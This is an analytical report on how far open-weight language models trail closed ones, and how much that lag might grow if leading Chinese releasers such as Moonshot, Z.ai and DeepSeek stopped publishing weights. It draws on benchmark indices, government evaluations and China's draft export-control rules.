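# How far open-weight AI models would fall behind if the leading releasers stopped

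## What the question asks, and who might stop

A large language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it for their own purposes, or try to train away its safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, even if its training data and code are private, as they usually are. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the Chinese developers who publish weights keep their training data and training code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private too, and sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API).

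In late 2026 the strongest closed models come from American companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, and the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. The Chinese models trail by some months. The Silicon Valley consensus in August was roughly six, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). That gap depends on a handful of companies continuing to give away models they could sell. If they stopped, people who use downloadable models would have to rely on what other developers publish, and today's figures do not show how far behind those models would be.

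### Months and points

The closed frontier is the best capability available at a given date from models whose developers keep the weights private, and the open frontier is the best available from models with published weights. The distance between them can be measured in two ways, which can move in opposite directions. The gap in points is the difference between their scores on the same day. The lag is the number of months since the closed frontier first reached the open frontier's current score.

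Suppose the best closed model scores 145 on some index in May and 150 in September, when the best open model scores 145. The gap is five points and the lag is four months. If closed models had instead reached 145 in July and still reached 150 in September, the gap would still be five points but the lag would be only two months, even though the open model is no better. The lag is roughly the gap divided by how fast the best closed score has recently risen, in points per month.

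At the other extreme, if every developer, open and closed, paused for a year, the gap would stay at five points while the lag grew by twelve months. Months are still the natural unit for measuring how long a capability is available only through an API before it appears in a downloadable model. But a lag in months always depends on an assumption about how fast the closed frontier advances.

Both measures require a score, and most of the scores in use come from two indices. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single number for each model from many benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The model's expected result on the benchmark is σ(a(C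 − D)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch fits all these numbers at once, so two models can receive comparable scores without having taken the same tests, provided that results from enough other models link those tests. This allows comparisons across several years, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy to tell new models apart. The scale is a convention (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so a point on it has no meaning of its own, unlike a percentage of problems solved.

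The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of benchmarks in areas such as coding, tool use and scientific reasoning. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial and open models. The index covers new open-weight models quickly, so it is useful for checking who is ahead in a given month. The company occasionally replaces easy benchmarks with harder ones and issues a new version, on which the same model can score many points lower. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and the index gives a sound estimate of the lag between two models only if both have scores on the same version.

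The choice of index also affects which model counts as the open frontier and how close it seems. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nathan Lambert reported in his newsletter Interconnects that it was second on one composite index, third on another from Artificial Analysis, and first on a ranking of web-design coding.

### Who publishes now, and who would be left

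Lambert's own ranking of developers that month put Moonshot third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) fifth and Alibaba eighth. He listed eight developers, each with its top model, and only beside these three, all of them Chinese, did he note open weights, published or promised. The leading releasers of late 2026, the developers whose models set the open frontier or come close to it, are these:

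- Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was in Lambert's judgement the strongest open model up to then;
- Z.ai, with the GLM series;
- DeepSeek, whose R1 model made Chinese open weights famous in January 2025;
- Alibaba, with the Qwen series;
- Xiaomi, the phone maker, with its MiMo models;
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up.

The developers likely to remain are mostly American. Thinking Machines, a start-up, released its first model, Inkling, in the summer of 2026; Lambert called it strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and has a commercial reason to continue, since people who run their own models buy chips. In March 2026 it also set up the Nemotron Coalition. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says that the coalition's members, including Thinking Machines and the French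 company Mistral, pool data, research and computing resources to build open models. Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Meta (Muse Glimmer) each publish some weights but keep their strongest models closed. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, and Arcee, a small American company, have far less money than any of these.

"The leading releasers stop" could therefore mean several things, and the answer changes a good deal with the meaning. Three versions cover most of the range:

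- Stop A: the one or two best releasers stop, and the other Chinese developers carry on.
- Stop B: all the leading Chinese developers stop.
- Stop C: as in B, and in addition the large Western companies publish only small models, of the kind that runs on a single machine.

After stop A, one of several close Chinese competitors takes over the open frontier. After stop B, the remaining developers take it over. Google and OpenAI already behave much as stop C describes, so the difference between B and C probably depends more on Nvidia than on any other developer. Without large models from Nvidia, only start-ups and non-profits would remain, and some of them rely on Nvidia's coalition for part of their computing.

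In each of these cases, the open frontier would stall but not get worse, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Kimi K3 would work as well the day after a stop as the day before. As an invented example, suppose that on the day of the stop the open frontier trails the closed frontier by four months, and the best remaining developer trails it by twelve. That developer needs another eight months to match the last model the leading releasers published. Until then no better open model is available, and the lag grows by one month each month, from four to twelve. It then levels off if the remaining developer keeps pace with the closed frontier.

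That last condition is the doubtful one, because the remaining developers learn from the companies that would be stopping. How much they would lose depends on what stops. A company can withhold its weights and still publish papers on its architecture and training methods. It can also keep selling API access, which lets others study the model's outputs and train on them. A stop that covered papers as well as weights would hurt the remaining developers more, and the effect would build up slowly.

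### Why the question is live

People have speculated that Beijing would close off Chinese models since DeepSeek released R1, but for a year and a half nothing came of it. Then, on 8 July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of Reuters' unnamed sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. The scope was undecided, the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Reuters also reported that participants at a May meeting of Chinese legal experts had proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers, with the most sensitive frontier models barred from public release or restricted to domestic use.

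Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. Lambert took this as a direct commitment to open models. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thought that conclusion was hasty because the same speech called for security and controllability. In his view, the government had not decided how to balance those goals with openness. Events since then fit Webster's account better.

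On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The entry that matters most for open weights is a licence requirement for the core technology of large models. By ChinaTalk's account it covers weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design and methods for training and inference, and it applies to any model that meets one of three tests:

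- training with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of the computation;
- a size of at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten.

The tests differ greatly in how many models they cover. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's estimates, found no released Chinese model above the compute threshold as of 20 October; the largest used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models exceeded two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of chips and favour very large networks that use only a small part of their parameters at each step, so their parameter counts are high relative to their compute. More models will pass two trillion parameters soon. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai already have models near or above one trillion, and Alibaba announced in September that it plans models of five to ten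 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten test is the vaguest. It can refer to overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name the ranking that counts. A ministry that wanted to could probably apply it to every leading releaser's best model.

The rest of the package suggests that the draft would not impose stop B, although that entry alone looks as if it would. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the fullest account in English, explains that the AI controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For restricted technology that a company wants to open-source, the draft provides for "automatic authorization". A ministry spokesman said that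 such exports could in essence go out as soon as the company files, according to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The controls would not cover access through APIs and apps.

So the draft would not by itself end open releases. Developers would need a permit before publishing a finished model, with a promise that it would be granted at once. That promise may not hold in every case. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, says it is unclear what the expedited procedure means in practice. The procedure also covers only restricted technologies, and the draft would prohibit some exports outright, including models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data".

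If the ministry sent a model down the ordinary route instead, the delay would be modest so long as the answer was yes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) sets out the two steps, with official time limits of 30 and 15 business days. Together they come to about nine weeks, which would add roughly two months to the lag. A refusal would be another matter, and nothing in the draft rules one out. (The ordinary procedure also presupposes a contract with a foreign buyer, and a public download has none, so the fit is awkward.)

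The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final text seems to have followed quickly, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the announcement as a consultation draft on 3 December. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters of the listed technologies to register with the ministry beforehand. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Two companies are a small sample, and the announcement gives the government's own account, but a ministry that wanted to stop open releases would be unlikely to have publicised these registrations.

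Companies may also stop for reasons of their own. According to Lambert, Chinese companies publish weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, above all from the San Francisco Bay Area, and could not get them otherwise. Webster adds that developers who are short of chips struggle to serve many users while also training the next model. Neither reason will necessarily last, and both are weakest for Alibaba, which has a large cloud business. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model behind its API, which Webster attributes to business reasons. It then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the newest flagship Qwen had come out without its weights. Even if Alibaba stopped for good, that would not amount to stop A on Lambert's July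 ranking, which placed Moonshot and Z.ai ahead of it.

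## How far open models trail today

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between five weeks and ten months behind the closed frontier. Estimates differ even for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails by about two months on one index and by eight in an American government test. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people measure and how they count the months.

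### Epoch's count, step by step

Epoch AI (2026) documents its method more fully than most. The estimate uses the ECI and covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that window, Epoch does the following:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already out.
2. Go back through the models that held the overall record, and find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model.
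3. Count the days from that date to the day in question.

The average of these daily counts is the lag.

The word "significantly" in step 2 refers to a statistical test. An ECI score is estimated from a limited set of benchmark results, and other results would have given a slightly different score. Epoch measures this uncertainty with a method called a bootstrap. It draws many random samples from all the results, with repeats allowed, refits the whole index on each sample, and compares the two models again. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having caught up, even if it trails in all the others.

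Epoch's scores show how much the lag depends on what counts as a match. On 28 May, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If an open model must match a score outright, the lag is counted from that November date and comes to 191 days, a little over six months. But a two-point difference is small when the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. If the bootstrap places it level with every record holder up to GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, the lag is counted from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models, and comes to 112 days, under four months.

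Epoch found an average lag of four months over the whole window, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch gave no interval for the lag in months, and the difference between four and six is probably the best available guide to how uncertain that figure is.

In October 2025, Epoch AI published an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025. The headline figure was three months, and the detailed results were 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Epoch plotted the open and closed records as two rising lines and averaged the horizontal distance between them over score levels, whereas the 2026 version averages over days. The later figure is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because it lies well inside the earlier interval and was calculated differently.

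The gap has also varied widely around this average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In the late summer of 2024, there was no measurable gap. Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was rated about as highly as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

### Other counts

Another analysis, from mid-2026, measures the lag separately on 17 benchmarks, 8 with private questions and 9 with public ones. It sets a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model doing so. Many benchmarks lack results for some important models, so the analysts excluded intervals that a missing model would probably have changed. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements first, and humans overruled some of them. About 110 intervals remained. The gap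 was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones, and it has grown on both since the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Counting only Chinese open models changes almost nothing after July 2024, so the lag of open models since then has in effect been the lag of Chinese developers.

The Artificial Analysis index gives shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes the 23 open models that each beat every earlier open model on version 4.1 of the index, and measures how long after the first closed model with an equal or higher score each one came out. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It was down to 3.4 months by mid-June 2026, when GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4.

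Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the lag had stayed flat at just under five months, averaged over 18 separate benchmarks that Artificial Analysis reports. Dborin made this count after distrusting an earlier result, in which a straight line through a similar falling series reached zero on the date in the title. On that date, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that Moonshot's latest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier.

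Two governments run their own tests, partly on tasks that developers have not seen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) combined the results with a statistical model much like the one behind the ECI, and found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which is about eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap, with GLM-5.2's overall capability close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

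Britain's AI Security Institute has measured only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models four months older. On the networks, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though the institute gives that comparison less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. In the institute's internal tests, open models from January to September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

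Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, too late for most of these counts. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed it between the closed models scoring just above and below it on two indices, using its own estimate of K3's ECI score because Epoch had not yet published one. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported on a version of the ECI for cyber skills, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

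| Count | Design | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025, averaged over score levels | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026, averaged over days | 4; 6 if the open score must be strictly higher |
| Benchmark-by-benchmark analysis, mid-2026 | 17 benchmarks, about 110 intervals | 8 to 10 on private benchmarks, 4 to 6 on public ones |
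| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index v4.1, 23 record-setting open models | 3.4 for GLM-5.2; from 2.2 to 9.8 over the series |
| Dborin, June 2026 | 18 benchmarks reported by Artificial Analysis, averaged | just under 5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9 benchmarks, two of them held out | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, 9 benchmarks; months counted between release dates | about 6 overall, about 4 on cyber |
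| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, between neighbouring closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 on Artificial Analysis; 4.4 to 5.3 on an estimated ECI |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier closed scores | 3.1 (93 days) |

### Why the figures differ

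Training towards public tests is probably the largest cause of the disagreement. The 17-benchmark analysis treats public and private tests the same way, and the gap is nearly twice as long on the private ones. CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro also supports this explanation. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as closed models two months older. CAISI found an eight-month gap using benchmarks it had committed to before seeing any results.

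V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on each of three public sets of competition mathematics, although both scored above 90%, where such tests separate models poorly. V4 Pro trailed by 44% to 60% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, and by 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outsiders have seen.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark without cheating, by training on practice environments built to closely resemble it. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch suspects that open ones do it more aggressively. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*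 reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks Artificial Analysis added. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65.

Poor hosting may account for some of the eight-to-ten-month gap in the private results. The owners of private benchmarks often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. This cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on a public science benchmark.

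Epoch's significance rule, by contrast, shortens the measured lag. The less certain an open model's score is, the more easily it "ties" with a much newer closed model, so a model can look closer to the frontier merely because it has few benchmark results. A model with even fewer results gets no score and drops out of the count, which makes the lag look longer, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Requiring a strictly higher score can also overstate the lag, because an open model that falls a fraction of a point short is matched to the previous closed record. Measured by the ECI, the lag in the first half of 2026 was probably between four and six months.

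The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows between open releases. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind on its release date and 191 days behind on 28 May. Epoch's daily average includes this growth. Raschka and yaroslavvb measure from release to release, which excludes it, so their figures are some weeks shorter for the same models.

The 17-benchmark analysis has the opposite problem. It records each gap on the date an open model closes it, and a new open model often closes several at once, some of them old. Kimi K2.5 is recorded as closing a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, although the model itself was less than ten months behind. This problem affects both public and private benchmarks, so the contrast between them still holds, but the estimate of eight to ten months is probably too high for the lag on a given day.

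Cloutier and colleagues use yet another starting point, the first strong closed model of each "era". Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era. Three eras, whose boundaries and benchmarks they chose themselves, are weak evidence for a trend. Catch-up time also measures how fast open developers copy one particular advance, which is not quite the same as the lag at a given date.

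A single matched score can also hide a model's weak areas. Kimi K3 trails by less than two months on Artificial Analysis and by about five on the estimated ECI. According to scaling01, 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index went to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Its hacking skills trailed too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks; the strongest models did so in 20 on average. PYMNTS reports that the newer K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark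 of financial research, but that is little evidence of how the two compare in other areas. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though K3 scores higher on the composite they built.

Nearly all of these figures leave out closed models that the public cannot use, and Epoch lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low. The omission affects the gap in points more than the lag in months. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, far above Kimi K3's 155.5. Including it widens the gap but doesn't change K3's lag, because other closed models had passed K3's level before Mythos Preview launched. The omission matters more when estimating how long open models will take to match today's best closed capability. If scaling01's trends hold, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview about 11 months after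 its launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14, which is about twice K3's lag behind earlier closed models.

### The lag on the day of a stop

The later calculations start from L₀, the lag on the day the leading releasers stop. A reasonable central value is six months, with a range of four to eight.

Epoch estimates a gap of four months under its lenient rule. Raschka's estimate of 93 days also grows to about four months after a few weeks without a better open model. A lower estimate requires a public index weighted towards the tasks that open models do best, as with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis. CAISI found a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also the lower end of the private-benchmark range. The upper end of that range partly reflects how that analysis dates its gaps. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025, using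 other people's data.

The central estimate of a six-month lag rests on several measurements with few faults in common: Epoch's strict rule, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 and, since Kimi K3, Epoch's cyber index, which shows a lag of six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists, under September, a small Epoch benchmark on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, which shows a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning. The weakness of this evidence is that the later figures cover specialized skills, and as of late October the same list showed no general lag from Epoch newer than May's. Raschka's count is more recent, but it compares scores at release and gives half the central estimate.

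L₀ could vary within the range depending on when the releasers stopped. It would be smallest if they stopped the day after a major release, and could be a month or two larger if they stopped just before one. Conditions in China may also change. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months, and suggests that the lag could reach nine as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips in Asia and closed developers make it harder to train on their models' outputs. The December count does not support that forecast so far, but the forecast is a reason to take the upper half of the range seriously for a stop in 2027.

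The central value of six months includes a correction because public tests understate how far open models trail. Most scores for the remaining developers come from public indices and lack this correction, so subtracting six months from a lag based on those scores would understate the extra delay. The uncorrected four months is a better baseline for that comparison.

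## How far behind the remaining developers are

We can simulate a stop with existing records by removing every model from the developers who would leave, then measuring the lag of the best remaining open model. We then compare this lag, L₁, with L₀, the lag when everyone publishes. This deletion test requires no forecast, but it is difficult to apply because it requires scores for the right models.

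### The test on Epoch's index

If all Chinese models are excluded, the obvious open model left on the ECI is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Epoch AI scored it at 140.8 in May 2026. In Epoch AI's record of the closed frontier, o1-mini scored 136.6 on 12 September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 on 17 December. The closed frontier therefore passed gpt-oss-120b's score with o1, so the open model was 7.6 months behind at release.

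If no better non-Chinese open model followed, that lag grew by a month every month and reached 17.3 months on 28 May 2026. With Chinese models included, the same strict rule gives a lag of 6.3 months on that day. On this reading, losing the Chinese models would have put the open frontier eleven months further behind.

The starting date is fairly certain. Epoch found that the closed frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and a line with that slope starting at o1-mini's score also reaches gpt-oss-120b's level in late December. The score itself is less certain, with a 90% interval from 135 to 148. Under Epoch's lenient rule, which counts a statistical tie as a match, the lag would probably be some months shorter.

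A bigger problem is that the 17-month figure assumes no remaining developer released a better model after gpt-oss-120b. Google released Gemma 4 31B on 2 April 2026, but Epoch's table lists it without a score. On the Artificial Analysis index, as of 4 June, Gemma 4 31B was clearly ahead of gpt-oss-120b, by 39.2 to 33.3, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was also ahead, at 36.0 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 17-month figure therefore describes the best remaining model with a known ECI score, which by then was no longer the best remaining model overall.

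### The test on the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis index covers more of the remaining developers. When Inkling came out on 15 July 2026, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported scores of 41 for Inkling, 38 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 29 for Gemma 4 31B and 24 for gpt-oss-120b. On the same version of the index, the best Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Excluding the Chinese models widens the gap between the best open and closed models from 9 points to 19.

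Turning those points into months requires the date on which a closed model first reached 41, and the previous version of the index helps to find it. Three American open models have scores on both versions:

| Model | Version of early June 2026 | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47.7 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.3 | 24 |

Each model lost nine or ten points when the index changed versions, so Inkling's 41 corresponds to about 51 on the older version. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led that version in January 2026 with 51, two points above Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, so Inkling was about seven months behind at release. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind at its release, by yaroslavvb's count on the same index.

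Seven months may be slightly too low. If the change of version lowered closed models' scores less than open models', some closed model reached the equivalent of 41 before GPT-5.2 did. But comparing scores on the older version, which requires no conversion, gives a similar lag. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on it, just below the 48 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released six and a half months earlier.

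The same scores can fill the hole in the ECI test, roughly. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2, have scores on both indices. They are 27 points apart on the July version and 12.2 apart in Epoch AI's scores of June 2026, so one Artificial Analysis point is worth about 0.45 ECI points in that range. On a straight line between the two:

- Gemma 4 31B would score about 143 on the ECI, a level that the closed frontier reached around February 2025;
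- Nemotron 3 Ultra would score about 147, which the closed frontier reached around June 2025;
- Inkling would score about 148, which the closed frontier reached around July 2025.

Counting Gemma 4 reduces the lag on 28 May 2026 from 17 months to about 15. Counting Nemotron 3 Ultra reduces it to 12 a week later, and Inkling was also about 12 months behind when it appeared in July. These estimates use Epoch's trend line. Comparing Inkling with individual closed models instead gives a lag of 11 to 15 months, depending on whether it ranks just above or just below OpenAI's o3. A curve that also passed through Claude Fable 5 would lower Inkling's score to about 146, which would support a lag closer to 15 months.

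So the same model is seven months behind on one index and about twelve on the other. Kimi K3 showed the same split, probably again because of the weight the Artificial Analysis index gave to agent tasks. Inkling did well on those, beating Kimi K2.6, then less than three months old, on benchmarks of office work and banking tasks. It did worse on a test of factual recall, where it scored below the leading open models and gave wrong answers to 63% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

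### Losing one leader and losing all of them

Based on ECI scores from June 2026, how far open-weight models would lag depends heavily on which developers stop releasing them. The table below gives the strict lag on 16 June, the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

| Developers struck out | Best open model left | ECI | Closed frontier passed it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | November 2025 | 6.9 |
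| Z.ai | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai and Moonshot | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | August 2025 | 10.3 |
| All Chinese developers | Nemotron 3 Ultra | about 147 (converted) | April to August 2025 | 10 to 14 |
| All Chinese developers, Nvidia's large models also missing | Gemma 4 31B | about 143 (converted) | December 2024 to March 2025 | 15 to 18 |

Losing the leading developer adds nothing to the lag here, since Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Losing the top two appears to add more than three months, but that jump arises because DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 0.3 points below GPT-5. The list of remaining developers also omits Xiaomi, whose MiMo V2.5 Pro had tied with Kimi K2.6 at 54 points in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. Losing both Z.ai and Moonshot would therefore probably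 have added a month or two at most.

Stop A costs more right after one developer has pulled ahead. Kimi K3 did so in July, with an ECI score that scaling01 estimated at 155.5. Striking out Moonshot the following week would have returned the open frontier to GLM-5.2 and added about three months to the lag. Moonshot was again ahead in November. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks large open models on a newer measure, the Progress Index, which uses the same kind of statistical model as the ECI. On 20 November the scores were:

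- Kimi K3.1 Pro, 341;
- Tencent's Hy4, 327;
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 324;
- GLM-5.3, 323;
- eight further entries, between 318 and 322.

The twelve entries come from nine developers, all Chinese. After Moonshot stopped releasing open weights, the open frontier would fall by more than another nine points only if all eight other developers stopped too.

Three of the nine (Tencent, Ant Group's InclusionAI and StepFun) do not usually count as leading releasers. If the other six stopped and these three continued, Hy4 would become the open frontier, and the result would look like stop A. Stop B has its full effect only if it covers every capable Chinese developer. A government rule could do that, but separate business decisions probably would not.

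A ban on models above the two-trillion-parameter limit in China's draft export rules would have lowered the open frontier by 14 points, the same as losing Moonshot alone. Of the models in this ranking, only Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 exceed that limit. Hy4 has 774 billion parameters, so a ban would have to cover much smaller models to lower the frontier further.

In the table above, stop C adds about three to five months to the lag under stop B, because Gemma 4 31B replaces Nemotron 3 Ultra. A month later it would have added almost nothing, because Inkling comes from a start-up. On 30 July, Thinking Machines also released Inkling Small, which scored 40, a point below Inkling, with less than a third of the parameters (Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026)). A limit on size alone may therefore set open models back by less than the difference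 between Gemma and Nemotron suggests.

### Releases since July

Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October, and Artificial Analysis (2026) called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. At its best setting, it scores 26 on Artificial Analysis' index (Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*). That score is hard to compare with earlier ones because the index changed again in the autumn. Inkling scored 41 in July, 25 on a later version of the index (Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*) and 12 by late November (Artificial Analysis' *Inkling*), although the model had not changed.

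If Mistral's 26 is comparable to Inkling's 25, the two models are about equal, and the best remaining developer made almost no progress between July and October. L₁ on this index would then have been about ten months in early October and over eleven by late November. If the 26 is instead comparable to Inkling's 12, Mistral Large 4 is a large improvement and L₁ is some months shorter. In either case, Mistral Large 4 counts as a replacement only if its weights are public.

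The evidence of progress is better for Thinking Machines. Its small open model Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on 20 November, apparently on the version of the index on which Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra both score 12. It had overtaken the best American open models of the summer within about four months, but was still far below Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 on the rebuilt index, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 65.

Inkling also fell relative to other open models. On the intermediate version it scored 25, above the median of 19 for large open models. By late November it scored 12, well below the median of 23. New Chinese releases raised the median, which explains part of the fall. The rest may reflect the new tests, most of which developers cannot train on. If so, public scores overstate the abilities of the remaining developers' models at least as much as those of the Chinese models.

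### What happened after earlier withdrawals

Developers have withdrawn from open release before, and two cases show how long a replacement took. In the first, OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019. It described its successor, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in a paper in May 2020, then offered that model only through an API. The volunteer group EleutherAI published much smaller substitutes, with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and 20 billion in February 2022.

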